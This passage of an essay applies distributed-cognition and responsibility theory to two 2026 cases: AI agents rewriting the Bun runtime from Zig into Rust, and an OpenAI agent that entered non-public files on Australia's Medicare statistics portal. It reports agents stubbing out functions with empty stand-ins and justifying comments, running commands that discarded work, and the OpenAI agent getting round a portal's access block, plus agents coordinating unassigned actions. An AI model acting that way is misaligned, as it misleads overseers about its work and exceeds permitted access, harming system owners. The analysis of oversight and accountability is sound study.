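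French law also makes it easier to convict the company than its staff. A person who contributed only indirectly to a death is guilty of this offence only if they deliberately breached a specific safety duty, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they could not have been unaware of. A company can be convicted for ordinary negligence. The court can therefore convict Airbus for the "indirect but certain" contributions on its list without finding that an engineer there knew how dangerous the icing was.

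The tracing condition requires more than this. On the distributed reading, the necessary understanding probably existed before the flight, spread between engineers who knew how the probes and flight controls behaved and some pilots who knew what the failure was like. On the single-person reading, someone had to be able to combine the two and see that they would have to answer for the result. A senior safety manager at either company might have been able to do this over months by reading the incident reports and questioning the engineers. The captain had less than three minutes, and his best evidence had just disappeared.

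Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash and heads a Brazilian association of victims' families, told AP that justice was still missing and that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time. A court could imprison one of them only on evidence of what that executive knew and failed to do.

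## AI agents rewriting the Bun software

In May 2026, AI agents directed by one engineer, Jarred Sumner, translated a program called Bun from one programming language into another in 11 days. The agents wrote and reviewed about a million lines of code, far more than Sumner could read in that time. In the earlier cases, by contrast, any understanding of the system belonged to people, and investigators could question those who survived.

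Bun runs JavaScript, a language best known from web pages, on servers and ordinary computers. Sumner wrote its first version. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, and he now works there. The fullest account of the rewrite is his own, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He used a pre-release version of an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, so his employer had an interest in the project's success. But Bun's code is public, and outsiders have checked parts of his account.

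The old version was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which the programmer must specify when to release each piece of memory. Forgetting to release memory causes a leak, and releasing the same memory twice may cause a crash. Bun had many such bugs. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many memory mistakes. In blocks of code marked "unsafe", the programmer is responsible for avoiding the mistakes the compiler can't check for. Bun needs many of these blocks because it relies on libraries written in C and C++.

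Sumner thought three engineers who knew Bun well would need about a year to do the translation by hand. He chose to keep Bun's design and make the Rust code resemble the Zig code as closely as possible, so his team could still find their way around the code.

### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide, which was about 600 lines long according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Other agents then went through Bun's data structures and made a table of how long each piece of memory had to stay valid. Sumner read both documents before the translation began.

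Sumner organised the agents in about 50 workflows, each a loop that repeated the same steps for one file or error after another. One agent did the work, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. He tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The full run went wrong after about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the code and were undoing each other's work. One agent ran a command that set unfinished changes aside, another ran one that brought them back, and a third ran one that discarded all changes not yet saved to the project's history. Sumner changed the workflow's instructions to ban these commands, then divided the agents among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

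By Gergely's account, the agents wrote the Rust code in about two days, but none of it worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow saved in files and divided among 64 agents. When a function would not compile, some agents replaced it with an empty stand-in, which removed the error without translating the function. They also wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the agents had stopped using such workarounds.

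Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, they make about 1.39 million checks. In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, but two days later the number was down to 23. On 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun. He puts the cost at about $165,000, based on the prices Anthropic charges its customers.

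Sumner read many of the workflows' outputs as they ran and compared much of the Rust code with the Zig code himself. He also checked that the reviewers were finding real differences between the two, and that the tests were running rather than being skipped. But he can't have read all 1,009,272 lines that the finished change added, because doing so within the 11 days would have meant reading about 3,800 lines an hour without sleep. He relied on the reviewers, the compiler and the tests to check the code he did not read.

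### Representations and checks

Hutchins described computation on the *Palau* as representations passing from one medium to another, and the Bun project fits that description well. A function in Zig became a function in Rust, then part of a running program, then a test result, and sometimes an error message that sent an agent back to the function. The main representations were these:

| Representation | What it stands for | Who uses it | What checks it |
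|---|---|---|---|
| Porting guide | How to express each Zig pattern in Rust | The agents that write and review | Agent reviewers, then Sumner |
| Lifetime table | How long memory must stay valid | The agents that write and review | Two reviewers per entry, then Sumner |
| Zig file | What the new code should do | The agents that write and review | The test suite and years of use |
| Record of changes | The lines an agent has added or removed | Two reviewers | The reviewers |
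| File of compiler errors | Places where the code breaks Rust's rules | The agents repairing that part | The next run of the compiler |
| Log of a failed test | A difference between expected and actual behaviour | The agents repairing that part | The next run of the test |
| Workflow instructions | How the agents should divide and do the work | All the agents | Sumner, by watching what the agents did |

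The file of compiler errors served much the same purpose as the *Palau*'s bearing log. Sumner's workflow ran the compiler only at the start of each round, because agents running it at the same time would have interfered with each other. The file stored each error until an agent was ready to deal with it.

The last checks, the compiler and the tests, were also like the ship's depth sounder, which helped because it did not depend on the bearings. They don't use a language model, so they can expose a mistake that every agent has missed.

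The accident with the shared copy is the best evidence that the whole arrangement was the right unit of analysis. Setting unfinished work aside is sensible for one programmer, and testing a single agent would not have revealed the problem. The damage came from many agents doing it in the same copy of the code. Sumner fixed the problem by changing the arrangement, without changing the model.

The software around a model, which engineers call its harness, supplies the model with memory, tools, instructions and checks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on harnesses and reaches a view close to Hutchins's. It starts from the psychologist Donald Norman's idea that a tool often changes a task instead of strengthening the person who uses it. Hutchins said much the same of the speed markers in the MD-80.

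Zhou and colleagues name three things that a harness moves out of the model:

- *Memory* keeps facts about earlier work, so the model can look them up.
- *Skills* are written procedures, so the model need not work out a method afresh each time.
- *Protocols* are fixed rules for dealing with tools and other agents, so the model need not improvise.

In Bun's case, the lifetime table was a form of memory, the porting guide was a skill, and the ban on certain commands was a simple protocol. The guide mattered because a model can only consider a limited amount of text at once. Without it, two agents might have translated the same Zig pattern in reasonable but incompatible ways.

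Zhou and colleagues also argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing the model's surroundings rather than the model. The Bun project supports this only in part. Two changes to the instructions stopped two kinds of failure while the model stayed the same. However, nobody ran the same workflows with a weaker model, so it's unclear how much of the project's success came from the harness. Zhou and colleagues treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as a design choice, and judge it by how well the resulting system works. Like Rupert's modest view of tools, this approach doesn't require calling the harness part of a mind.

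### What the checks missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from lines of code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One example involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition is false. In Zig, Bun's assertion was an ordinary function, so the code inside its brackets always ran. The Rust version is left out of the finished product, along with everything in its brackets. In one assertion, that code also added a file to a list that Bun uses to update web pages during development, so the feature worked in the developers' test version but failed in some cases in the version for users.

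Another fault arose when an agent temporarily set the size of a block of storage to 64, where the original had 2,048. The agent added a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but none did. Bun could then hold about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. On the *Palau*, Chief Richards had told a particular sailor to watch the depth sounder, but the comment in Bun's code didn't specify who should correct the number.

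Outsiders found a different kind of problem within days of the merge. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a report that one function could leave the program with a reference to memory that was no longer valid, even though the function was not marked unsafe. Programmers who call an unmarked function assume that the compiler has ruled out such mistakes, so the proposed fix was to mark it. According to the changelog *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), Bun added a tool three days after the merge to detect invalid uses of memory, and fixed a serious fault of this general kind.

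On 21 May, Bun published *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated audit of its code. The audit counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that programmers could replace about 9,300 of them with safe code. For the questions that required reading each block, two agents classified the blocks separately and a third settled their disagreements. The count is easy to repeat with a search command, but the estimate depends on the agents' judgement. In July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the "unsafe" keyword.

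Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a complaint that someone changed some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner writes that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but someone could still have changed them. Changing a test can be legitimate. One test passed only if Bun failed to read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory per level and could read it. The complaint is serious only if someone weakened a test to hide a fault, and neither account shows whether anyone did.

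Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun team, makes the sharpest criticism. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. "Unreviewed" is unfair, since agents reviewed all of it and Sumner read a good deal. But Kelley is right that passing the old tests shows only that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations they cover. The compiler adds a check that the Zig version never had, for exactly the memory mistakes that had troubled Bun. Both checks are weakest inside the unsafe blocks, where the compiler can't fully check memory safety and the tests may never trigger the fault.

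Users have also provided evidence that the new version works. The old version's memory use kept growing, which caused problems for the database company Prisma. In a trial that repeatedly read the same file, the old version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed below about 120 megabytes through 4,096 rounds. Prisma isn't neutral, because it built a product on the new version, but the trial was public and others could repeat it. Prisma adds that the unsafe code still needs auditing and that the translated code still needs review, in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

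More than ten weeks after the merge, Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found no official release and noted that Anthropic's staff were still busy with the code. Sumner and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, announced the first official release in Rust on 20 August. The 11 days are therefore the time it took to pass the tests, and the team needed longer to produce a version it was willing to release to everyone.

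### Hutchins's linked networks

Reviewers could protect Bun from a bad translation only if they did not all make the same mistake. Hutchins's simulations with small neural networks show how members of a group can come to share a mistake.

Each unit in one of these networks stood for a hypothesis about a feature of a situation, and its activity level represented confidence in that hypothesis. Units raised each other's activity if their hypotheses were compatible and lowered it if they were not. Left alone, a network settled on a set of compatible hypotheses, even if a little of its evidence contradicted them.

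Hutchins then linked the networks so that a unit's activity in one affected the matching unit in others. He could vary how strong the links were, which networks they joined and when they began to operate. When a network has strong links from the start, other networks influence it before its own evidence has had much effect.

A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why this is dangerous. Three members have to choose between two interpretations. Each has a leaning between −1, for the wrong interpretation, and +1, for the right one. When they communicate, each updates its leaning once:

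new leaning = own leaning + w × (sum of the other two leanings)

Here w is the strength of the links. Each member then settles fully on whichever interpretation it leans towards, at −1 or +1.

Suppose the first member starts at −0.9 because of a misleading clue, and the other two start at +0.2. Without communication, two of the three settle on the right answer. If they communicate before settling, with w = 0.4, each of the other two moves to 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.9 + 0.2) = −0.08, and all three settle on the wrong answer. If they settle first, their positions are −1, +1 and +1. When they then communicate, the two who are right stay at +1 and the other moves only to −0.2, so the group still disagrees but the majority is right.

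Agreement also makes a mistake harder to correct. Suppose new evidence adds 1.5 to each member's leaning. A member working alone at −1 would move to +0.5 and change its mind. In a group that agrees on the wrong answer, each member moves only to −1 + 0.4 × (−2) + 1.5 = −0.3, so nobody changes their mind. Each member treats the others' agreement as further evidence, although they all relied on the same misleading clue.

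The drawback of waiting to communicate is that the group may end up with a disagreement it needs some other way to settle. In the Bun workflows, the agent that applied the corrections had to settle disagreements.

### Whether the reviewers were independent

Sumner's workflow avoided the most obvious form of this problem. Each reviewer started with a separate context (the text a model works from) that did not include the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code. In his outline, the two reviewers also worked at the same time, and corrections began only after both had finished, so neither could persuade the other during the review.

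His reason for the separation is that an agent that has written code wants others to accept it. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on what agents want, is that the writer's context contains the reasoning that led to the code, so a reviewer that reads that context is likely to reach the same conclusion.

The separation was probably not as complete as Sumner suggests. He writes in one place that a reviewer gets the changes "and nothing else", but in his description of the trial run, the reviewers also compared the new file with the original and the two guides, which they would have needed to do to check a translation. The guides therefore strongly influenced every agent from the start. If the porting guide recommended a Rust pattern that worked differently from the Zig one, the writer would use it and both reviewers would find that the code followed the guide, much as two pilots can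 set matching speeds from the same wrong card.

All the agents also used the same model. Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistake if they learned it in the same training. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 200 out of 1,000 faults. If their misses are unrelated, about 40 faults will get past both. But suppose the model always misses 100 of the faults, and each reviewer misses another 100 at random from the remaining 900. Each reviewer still misses 200, but about 111 now get past both. Adding more reviewers that use the same model would reduce the 11 shared by chance, but all of them would still miss the other 100.

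Some evidence suggests that separate runs of a model do not simply repeat each other. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) tested AI agents as auditors of Rust code that connects to C and C++, much like Bun's. Repeated audits only partly agreed, so several together found more faults than any single audit. Agents that could read a project's list of known bugs tended to restate it. These results support Sumner's two main choices, to use more than one reviewer and to limit what each one saw. They don't show how many faults every auditor missed.

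The faults that reached Bun's users suggest that shared blind spots mattered. Most of the 19 known faults were in pairs of nearly identical lines, which give a reviewer little reason to look harder. But people also overlook small differences like these, so the faults don't prove that a mixture of models or a human reviewer would have done better. Sumner gives three examples of bugs the two reviewers caught, but not their overall success rate or how often they disagreed. The reviewers were independent enough to be useful, but not to count as two separate opinions. Bun's strongest independent evidence came from the compiler, the tests and the people who used early versions.

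### How the agents differed from a crew

In some ways, the work of Bun's agents was easier to observe than a sailor's. The agents coordinated through files and instructions, and the project's history records 6,502 changes with a description of each. On a ship, an observer won't know that a plotter doubts a bearing unless the plotter mentions it.

But a record is useful only if somebody can take it in. Several people on the *Palau* could see a half-mile-wide triangle at a glance. In the busiest hour of the Bun project, the agents saved 695 sets of changes, or about one every five seconds. Anyone was free to read them, but they came too fast for a person to keep up.

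The processes that produced the changes are also harder to examine. Researchers can link some activity inside a language model to recognisable concepts, but they can't yet fully explain why a model wrote a particular line. The explanation an agent writes beside its code is useful evidence, but it may not describe what led to that code. The comments justifying empty stand-ins showed this risk by making unfinished work look like a considered decision.

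A shipmate can't look inside a sailor's head either, but can question him and check his answers against years of working together. Sumner could ask Claude about any line of code, but a new agent without the original context would have to work out why it was written from the same files he could read.

The *Palau*'s sailors could catch each other's errors because senior sailors had done the junior jobs. The abilities of Bun's agents overlapped even more, because the same model could write, review or correct code. However, an agent that had spent an hour repairing memory errors was no better at reviewing the next day. A lesson lasted only if someone added it to the guide, the instructions or the tests.

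Sumner did most of this himself. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions so that all the agents would stop making it. A crew can rarely correct a habit so quickly, but a bad instruction would have reached all the agents just as fast.

Sumner also decided who did what, whereas the *Palau*'s team worked out a new routine by adapting to each other after the gyrocompass failed. But agents don't always stick to an assigned plan. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had coordinated on an action nobody had assigned them.

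The distributed view therefore explains the organisation of the Bun project better than it explains the agents. It helps explain why the shared copy caused trouble, why a temporary number stayed in place and why two reviewers were less useful than two independent opinions, but not why the model made a particular mistake. Hutchins could partly explain the crew's mistakes using sailors' accounts of their work and common knowledge about human attention. We have no equally reliable knowledge about language models.

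### What Sumner understood

Two days after the merge, software developer Jiacai Liu argued that code nobody on the team has fully read is a black box to its maintainers, however good the tests are. Liu (2026) added that in the early days Sumner had mostly been taking risks for himself, but now the risk fell on engineers who depend on Bun and on the people they serve.

Anthropic put the Rust version of Bun into its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, two months before Bun's official release. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the installed program. Many Claude Code users may not have known that they were running newly translated code.

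Calling the rewritten code a "black box" is an overstatement, however, because Sumner knew the Zig code well and the agents had kept its structure and most of its names. If a user reported a fault, he or a colleague could find the matching Zig function and compare it with the new version. Gergely likewise thinks that a project like this needs an engineer who knows the code very well, in addition to thorough tests.

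How far Sumner met the tracing condition depends partly on which system we mean. He designed and understood the workflows that did the translating, had seen several ways they could fail, and pressed the button that merged their work. For the workflows, he seems to meet the condition even on the single-person reading, much as the *Palau*'s navigator did for the ship's ordinary routine.

The program they produced is a harder case. On 14 May, Sumner could explain what each major part of Bun was for, but he could not vouch for every line. The condition only required him to be "in the position to understand" what Bun could do and what might go wrong. If an engineer can check 500 lines an hour, reading the whole change would take about 2,000 hours, or ten weeks for a team of five. The team had 14 weeks between the merge and the official release, so it had a realistic opportunity to read everything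 before most users received it, though Sumner doesn't claim that it did. Claude Code's users got the new version less than five weeks after the merge.

Sumner could have understood the risks without reading every line. Any experienced Rust programmer knows that some assertions disappear from the finished program, and could have searched for those that also did other work. He was therefore in a position to foresee that fault, even though no reviewer pointed it out. It would be fair to criticise him for not searching, but only mildly, because the fault affected a development feature in a version that the team had not yet officially released. Blaming him for an obscure memory error that the compiler, the tests and several rounds of review all missed would be much less fair.

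He would owe users an explanation in either case, because he decided how to do the translation and when to merge it. His public account of the mistakes is the kind of response answerability requires. Anthropic would owe an explanation too, because it chose to give its customers the new version early. Neither could reasonably reply that an agent had written the faulty line and two other agents had approved it.

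Sumner's position depended on the new code staying close to the old. He plans to reshape it gradually into more natural Rust, and each change will make his team's knowledge of the Zig version a little less useful. By Lockwood's count, the number of undecided changes proposed by Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July. If the team accepts such changes faster than its members can read them, it could eventually own a program that no one there understands.

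## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Sumner has published an account of how he directed the Bun agents. Much less is public about the people behind an OpenAI agent that in June 2026 got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of the breach by August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

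OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the portal as academics do when they look up health statistics. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent found a way around the block. The files it read contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

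In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on them for a detailed timeline:

| Date (Australian eastern time) | What happened | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent got into the non-public files | Nobody, as far as public accounts show |
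| By 12 August | OpenAI documented the breach during a review of billions of agent runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public | Nobody new, because no one noticed the email that day |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff found the email in a daily check | The cybersecurity team at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
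| 15 September | The team confirmed the weakness, and the agency took the portal offline | More of the agency's executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefed its minister's advisers | The office of the minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office passed on the news | The prime minister's office and, the same day, the AI Safety Institute |
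| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach | The public |

Earlier reports dated the breach to 18 June. The two dates are compatible, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco.

Accounts differ on what the agent was doing. OpenAI described its work as an internal evaluation in a statement in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls it a training exercise. The difference could matter because different people may have been in charge of evaluation and training.

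The government's first account also needed correcting. In September, Marles said that the agent's interactions with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. Kwon said OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

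A government taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese also wanted the investigation to examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach.

### Who understood which part of the risk

Four groups of people could have held part of the understanding needed to foresee the breach or stop it:

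| Group | What public accounts establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Those who trained the model | The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models | Whether they had seen it get round a refusal before |
| Those who set its task | They asked about medical spending, and the agent could reach live websites | Who they were, what limits they set, and whether they knew about the missing safeguards |
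| Those who watched the logs | A later review found the breach by 12 August | Whether anyone was watching in June |
| The portal's operators | They ran a dated system and did not detect the breach | Whether they already knew of the weakness, and what their own logs showed |

The same engineer could have chosen the task, known about the missing safeguards and had access to the logs. The understanding would then have been much less scattered than the table suggests.

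No public evidence shows that anyone connected the separate pieces of information before the breach. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had established what the agent did. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

OpenAI said it spent the time between its discovery and its email "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. But Services Australia was better placed to check the facts, because it had the server. Its staff confirmed the weakness four days after they found the email, including a weekend, whereas OpenAI had kept the information to itself for at least 29 days. Kwon now accepts that it is better to warn people even with partial information.

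### Was anyone in a position to understand?

The single-person reading of the tracing condition requires that at least one person could have understood both what the agent might do and their own accountability for it. Whether anyone met this requirement depends on how specific the understanding had to be. Probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agent would get into this portal. But foreseeing the general risk required knowing only that the agent lacked the usual safeguards, that it could reach live websites, and that weeks might pass before anyone noticed any misbehavior.

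All three facts concerned OpenAI's own arrangements, so a manager with authority over the tests could probably have learned them in an afternoon by questioning colleagues. If there was such a manager, one person could have understood the risk, even if that person never asked. This is an inference from how the tests worked, since OpenAI has not said publicly who approved them or what those people knew.

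The manager would also have had to realise that people outside the company could hold them accountable. That is less certain, because people can easily think of an internal test as affecting only the company that runs it. Engineers who knew about the missing safeguards could also have assumed, like the weapon's programmers in the earlier example, that whoever chose the tasks was responsible.

The distributed reading is easier to satisfy, because three different people could each know one of the three facts. But it is unclear about whose knowledge we may combine. Suppose the portal's operators knew about its weakness. Their knowledge would complete the explanation of how the breach could happen, but it would be odd to say that OpenAI's agent was under human control partly because of what people in Australia who had never heard of it knew. At a minimum, the distributed reading should count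 only people who could influence the agent or warn someone who could.

Even if the tracing condition had been met, the agent would still have had to meet the tracking condition by responding to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The portal's refusal gave it a clear reason to stop. By going around the refusal, it failed to respond to the wishes of the portal's owners and, if OpenAI's account is right, of the agent's developers.

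Just as a pilot should check a cockpit before taking charge of it, the people who set the task should have asked how the agent behaved when a website blocked it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make such checks too difficult, so the people who trained the agent should have made this information easy to find.

### Responsibility without fault

One way to deal with scattered understanding is to assign responsibility regardless of what anyone understood. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes this for harms caused by many individually harmless actions.

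Alice and Bob may each intend something different and together cause a harm that neither intended. Floridi argues that if we consider only intentions, nobody will be responsible for such harms. He suggests starting instead with whoever or whatever the actions affected, and asking whether they are now better or worse off.

Floridi's procedure treats people, programs and groups as a network. An investigator first works out which members of the network helped to cause the harm, then passes full responsibility back to each of them by default, whatever they intended, though there may be grounds for overriding the default. Floridi draws on strict liability, under which the law can hold someone liable without proof of fault. He also borrows the idea of common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Presumably, people who all know that they will be responsible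 for the result have a reason to check on one another.

It is unclear whether the Medicare breach is the kind of case Floridi has in mind. Training a model, asking it about medical spending and keeping an old portal online all look harmless on their own. But if someone knowingly gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to live websites, that may have been careless in itself. Floridi sees no special conceptual problem when harm comes from actions that were already wrong, because the people who did them are responsible.

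If his proposal applies, OpenAI has to help repair the damage and change how it runs its agents, even if no one has proved negligence. Each engineer whose work contributed is also fully responsible by default. This responsibility is most plausible as a duty to cooperate. An engineer who did nothing wrong can still be obliged to tell investigators what they did and help prevent it from happening again.

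The proposal also makes Services Australia fully responsible by default, because the breach could not have happened without its portal. Hanson's view had a similar difficulty with the murder victim. Floridi can avoid this result by overriding the default, but he needs a reason to do so. The most natural reason is that the agency could not reasonably have known about the weakness or prevented the breach. Relying on that reason would make what people knew decisive after all.

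How understanding is distributed therefore does not affect how Floridi first assigns responsibility, but it may determine who keeps it. This approach suits his aim of shifting ethics from punishing individuals to preventing harm, but it gives a court very little help in deciding whether an engineer deserves a penalty.

### Four gaps instead of one

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that nobody might be responsible for what learning machines do, because nobody can fully predict or control them. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that he described only one of at least four gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The distinction is useful here because the spread of understanding affects each gap differently.

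A gap in culpability, or blameworthiness, can open when a harm was avoidable but everyone who contributed to it has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before AI, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds the same problem with AI agents, where it is hard to blame any one user, developer or deployer because none of them has complete control over what an agent does.

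There may be a culpability gap for the breach itself. If the trainers didn't know that the agent would have access to live websites, and those who set the task didn't know that it lacked safeguards, both groups have an excuse. Each excuse is weaker the more easily that group could have asked the other.

There is no such gap for the delay. Once the security team had documented the breach, the people who decided not to tell Australia yet, or who could have told it and did not, had the main fact. OpenAI has not publicly named them, but that doesn't mean nobody is to blame. They could argue, as Kwon did, that the situation was new. A few days of checking would have been reasonable, but the defence weakened with each week, especially as OpenAI had begun its review after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. By August, the company knew that its agents could break into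 other organisations' systems.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others, which makes it similar to answerability. OpenAI has met this duty only in part. It said that its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", which explains the agent's purpose but not why it kept going after a refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are particularly concerned about engineers who struggle to discuss with one another what their system is meant to do. If the people who trained the agent, set its task and reviewed its logs have never compared what they know, OpenAI can't give a full explanation until they do. On this view, each of them owes the others an honest account of their part, and OpenAI must put the accounts together. It can't use the spread of understanding among them as a reason for saying nothing.

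Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define public accountability as the duty of public agents to explain their actions to a public forum. Here, Services Australia and its minister owe Australians an explanation of why such an old portal was still online, why nobody detected the breach, and why the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. The tabled messages show officials preparing for such questions. One of Gallagher's staff suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised". But the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wanted OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He may have had good security reasons, but such an agreement would have let the two organisations decide together when the public found out.

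OpenAI doesn't fit this category well because it is not a public agency. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about governments that use private AI systems to help make decisions, whereas here a private company's agent entered a government system uninvited. Kwon's appearance before the committee suggests that a company in that position should also have to explain itself in public. For now, whether it does so depends largely on political pressure and the company's cooperation. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which would make some of that explanation a legal duty. OpenAI says it would welcome the requirement.

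Active responsibility is the duty to promote shared goals and values, which includes preventing harm. A gap arises when people who design or use AI are unaware of this duty, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. Before the test began, somebody at OpenAI needed to ask what the agent would do if a website refused it. Like the captain of the *McCain*, that person had a duty to gather enough understanding, but did not need to have all of it personally. The company had a duty to give its staff a procedure for doing this, and the time and authority to use it. Individual engineers had a duty to warn their colleagues about any danger they could see from their own position, even if preventing it was someone else's job.

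### A gap in control

Baum and colleagues think the main task is to build systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, rather than to find someone to blame. Following a 2023 article by Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, they call this closing a "control-gap". *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* counts Hindriks and Veluwenkamp among the philosophers who challenge or deny the existence of responsibility gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) takes a related approach, calling the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

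The Medicare breach supports Baum and colleagues in one important respect. Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact, which seems fair given the harm done. But the harm was low partly because this portal held no patient records. An agent that works around a refusal on a harmless site might do the same on a hospital's site. Assessing control therefore means asking what else the same agent could have done, rather than starting from the damage, as people looking for a culprit tend to do.

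Control can also fail when no team takes what looks like a serious risk. As an invented example, suppose an agent gets around a refusal in one of every ten million runs. A team planning 10,000 runs has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, which it may reasonably consider negligible. But if the whole company carries out two billion runs, it should expect about 200 incidents. Only someone who knows the company's total can see this risk. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways.

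Baum and colleagues want whoever deploys an agent to set out its purpose, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand control back to a person. A refusal from a government website is an obvious example of when it should do so. If nobody at OpenAI had written such instructions, the fault would lie with those who prepared the task. If the agent had ignored a clear instruction to stop, the fault would more likely lie in how the company had built or contained it. OpenAI owes an explanation in both cases, because it made the agent and set it to work. Which individuals must contribute to that explanation depends on facts the company has not made public.

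Someone also has to read the records afterwards and correct the agent's instructions. OpenAI has said it is spending more than US$500,000 a day on searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using its own models and around 7,000 specialised processors. People can't read that much, so they depend on AI models to choose what they see. Baum and colleagues hold that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent that it can't oversee properly. For OpenAI, this would mean keeping such agents off live websites, even in tests, until it could reliably stop them or quickly notice when they misbehaved. Anyone with the authority to approve a test would have a duty to refuse until then.

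Their framework has to be extended to cover this case. They developed it for one person who supervises one or more agents, and say that it doesn't yet cover institutions or several people who share oversight. At OpenAI, the difficulty may have been that several people shared oversight. On the control-gap view, scattered understanding creates a risk that the company has to reduce before it runs the agent, whether or not anyone could later be excused because of it.

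People decided when to write to Australia after the security team had documented the breach, so better control of the agent would not have resolved the question of the delay. Blame also has a practical use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and the same applies to reporting it.

A legal deadline could help get breaches reported sooner, before anyone has settled who was at fault. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the breach within three days of documenting it, Services Australia would have heard by the middle of August. If the agency had then acted as quickly as it did in September, it could have taken the portal offline more than three weeks earlier.
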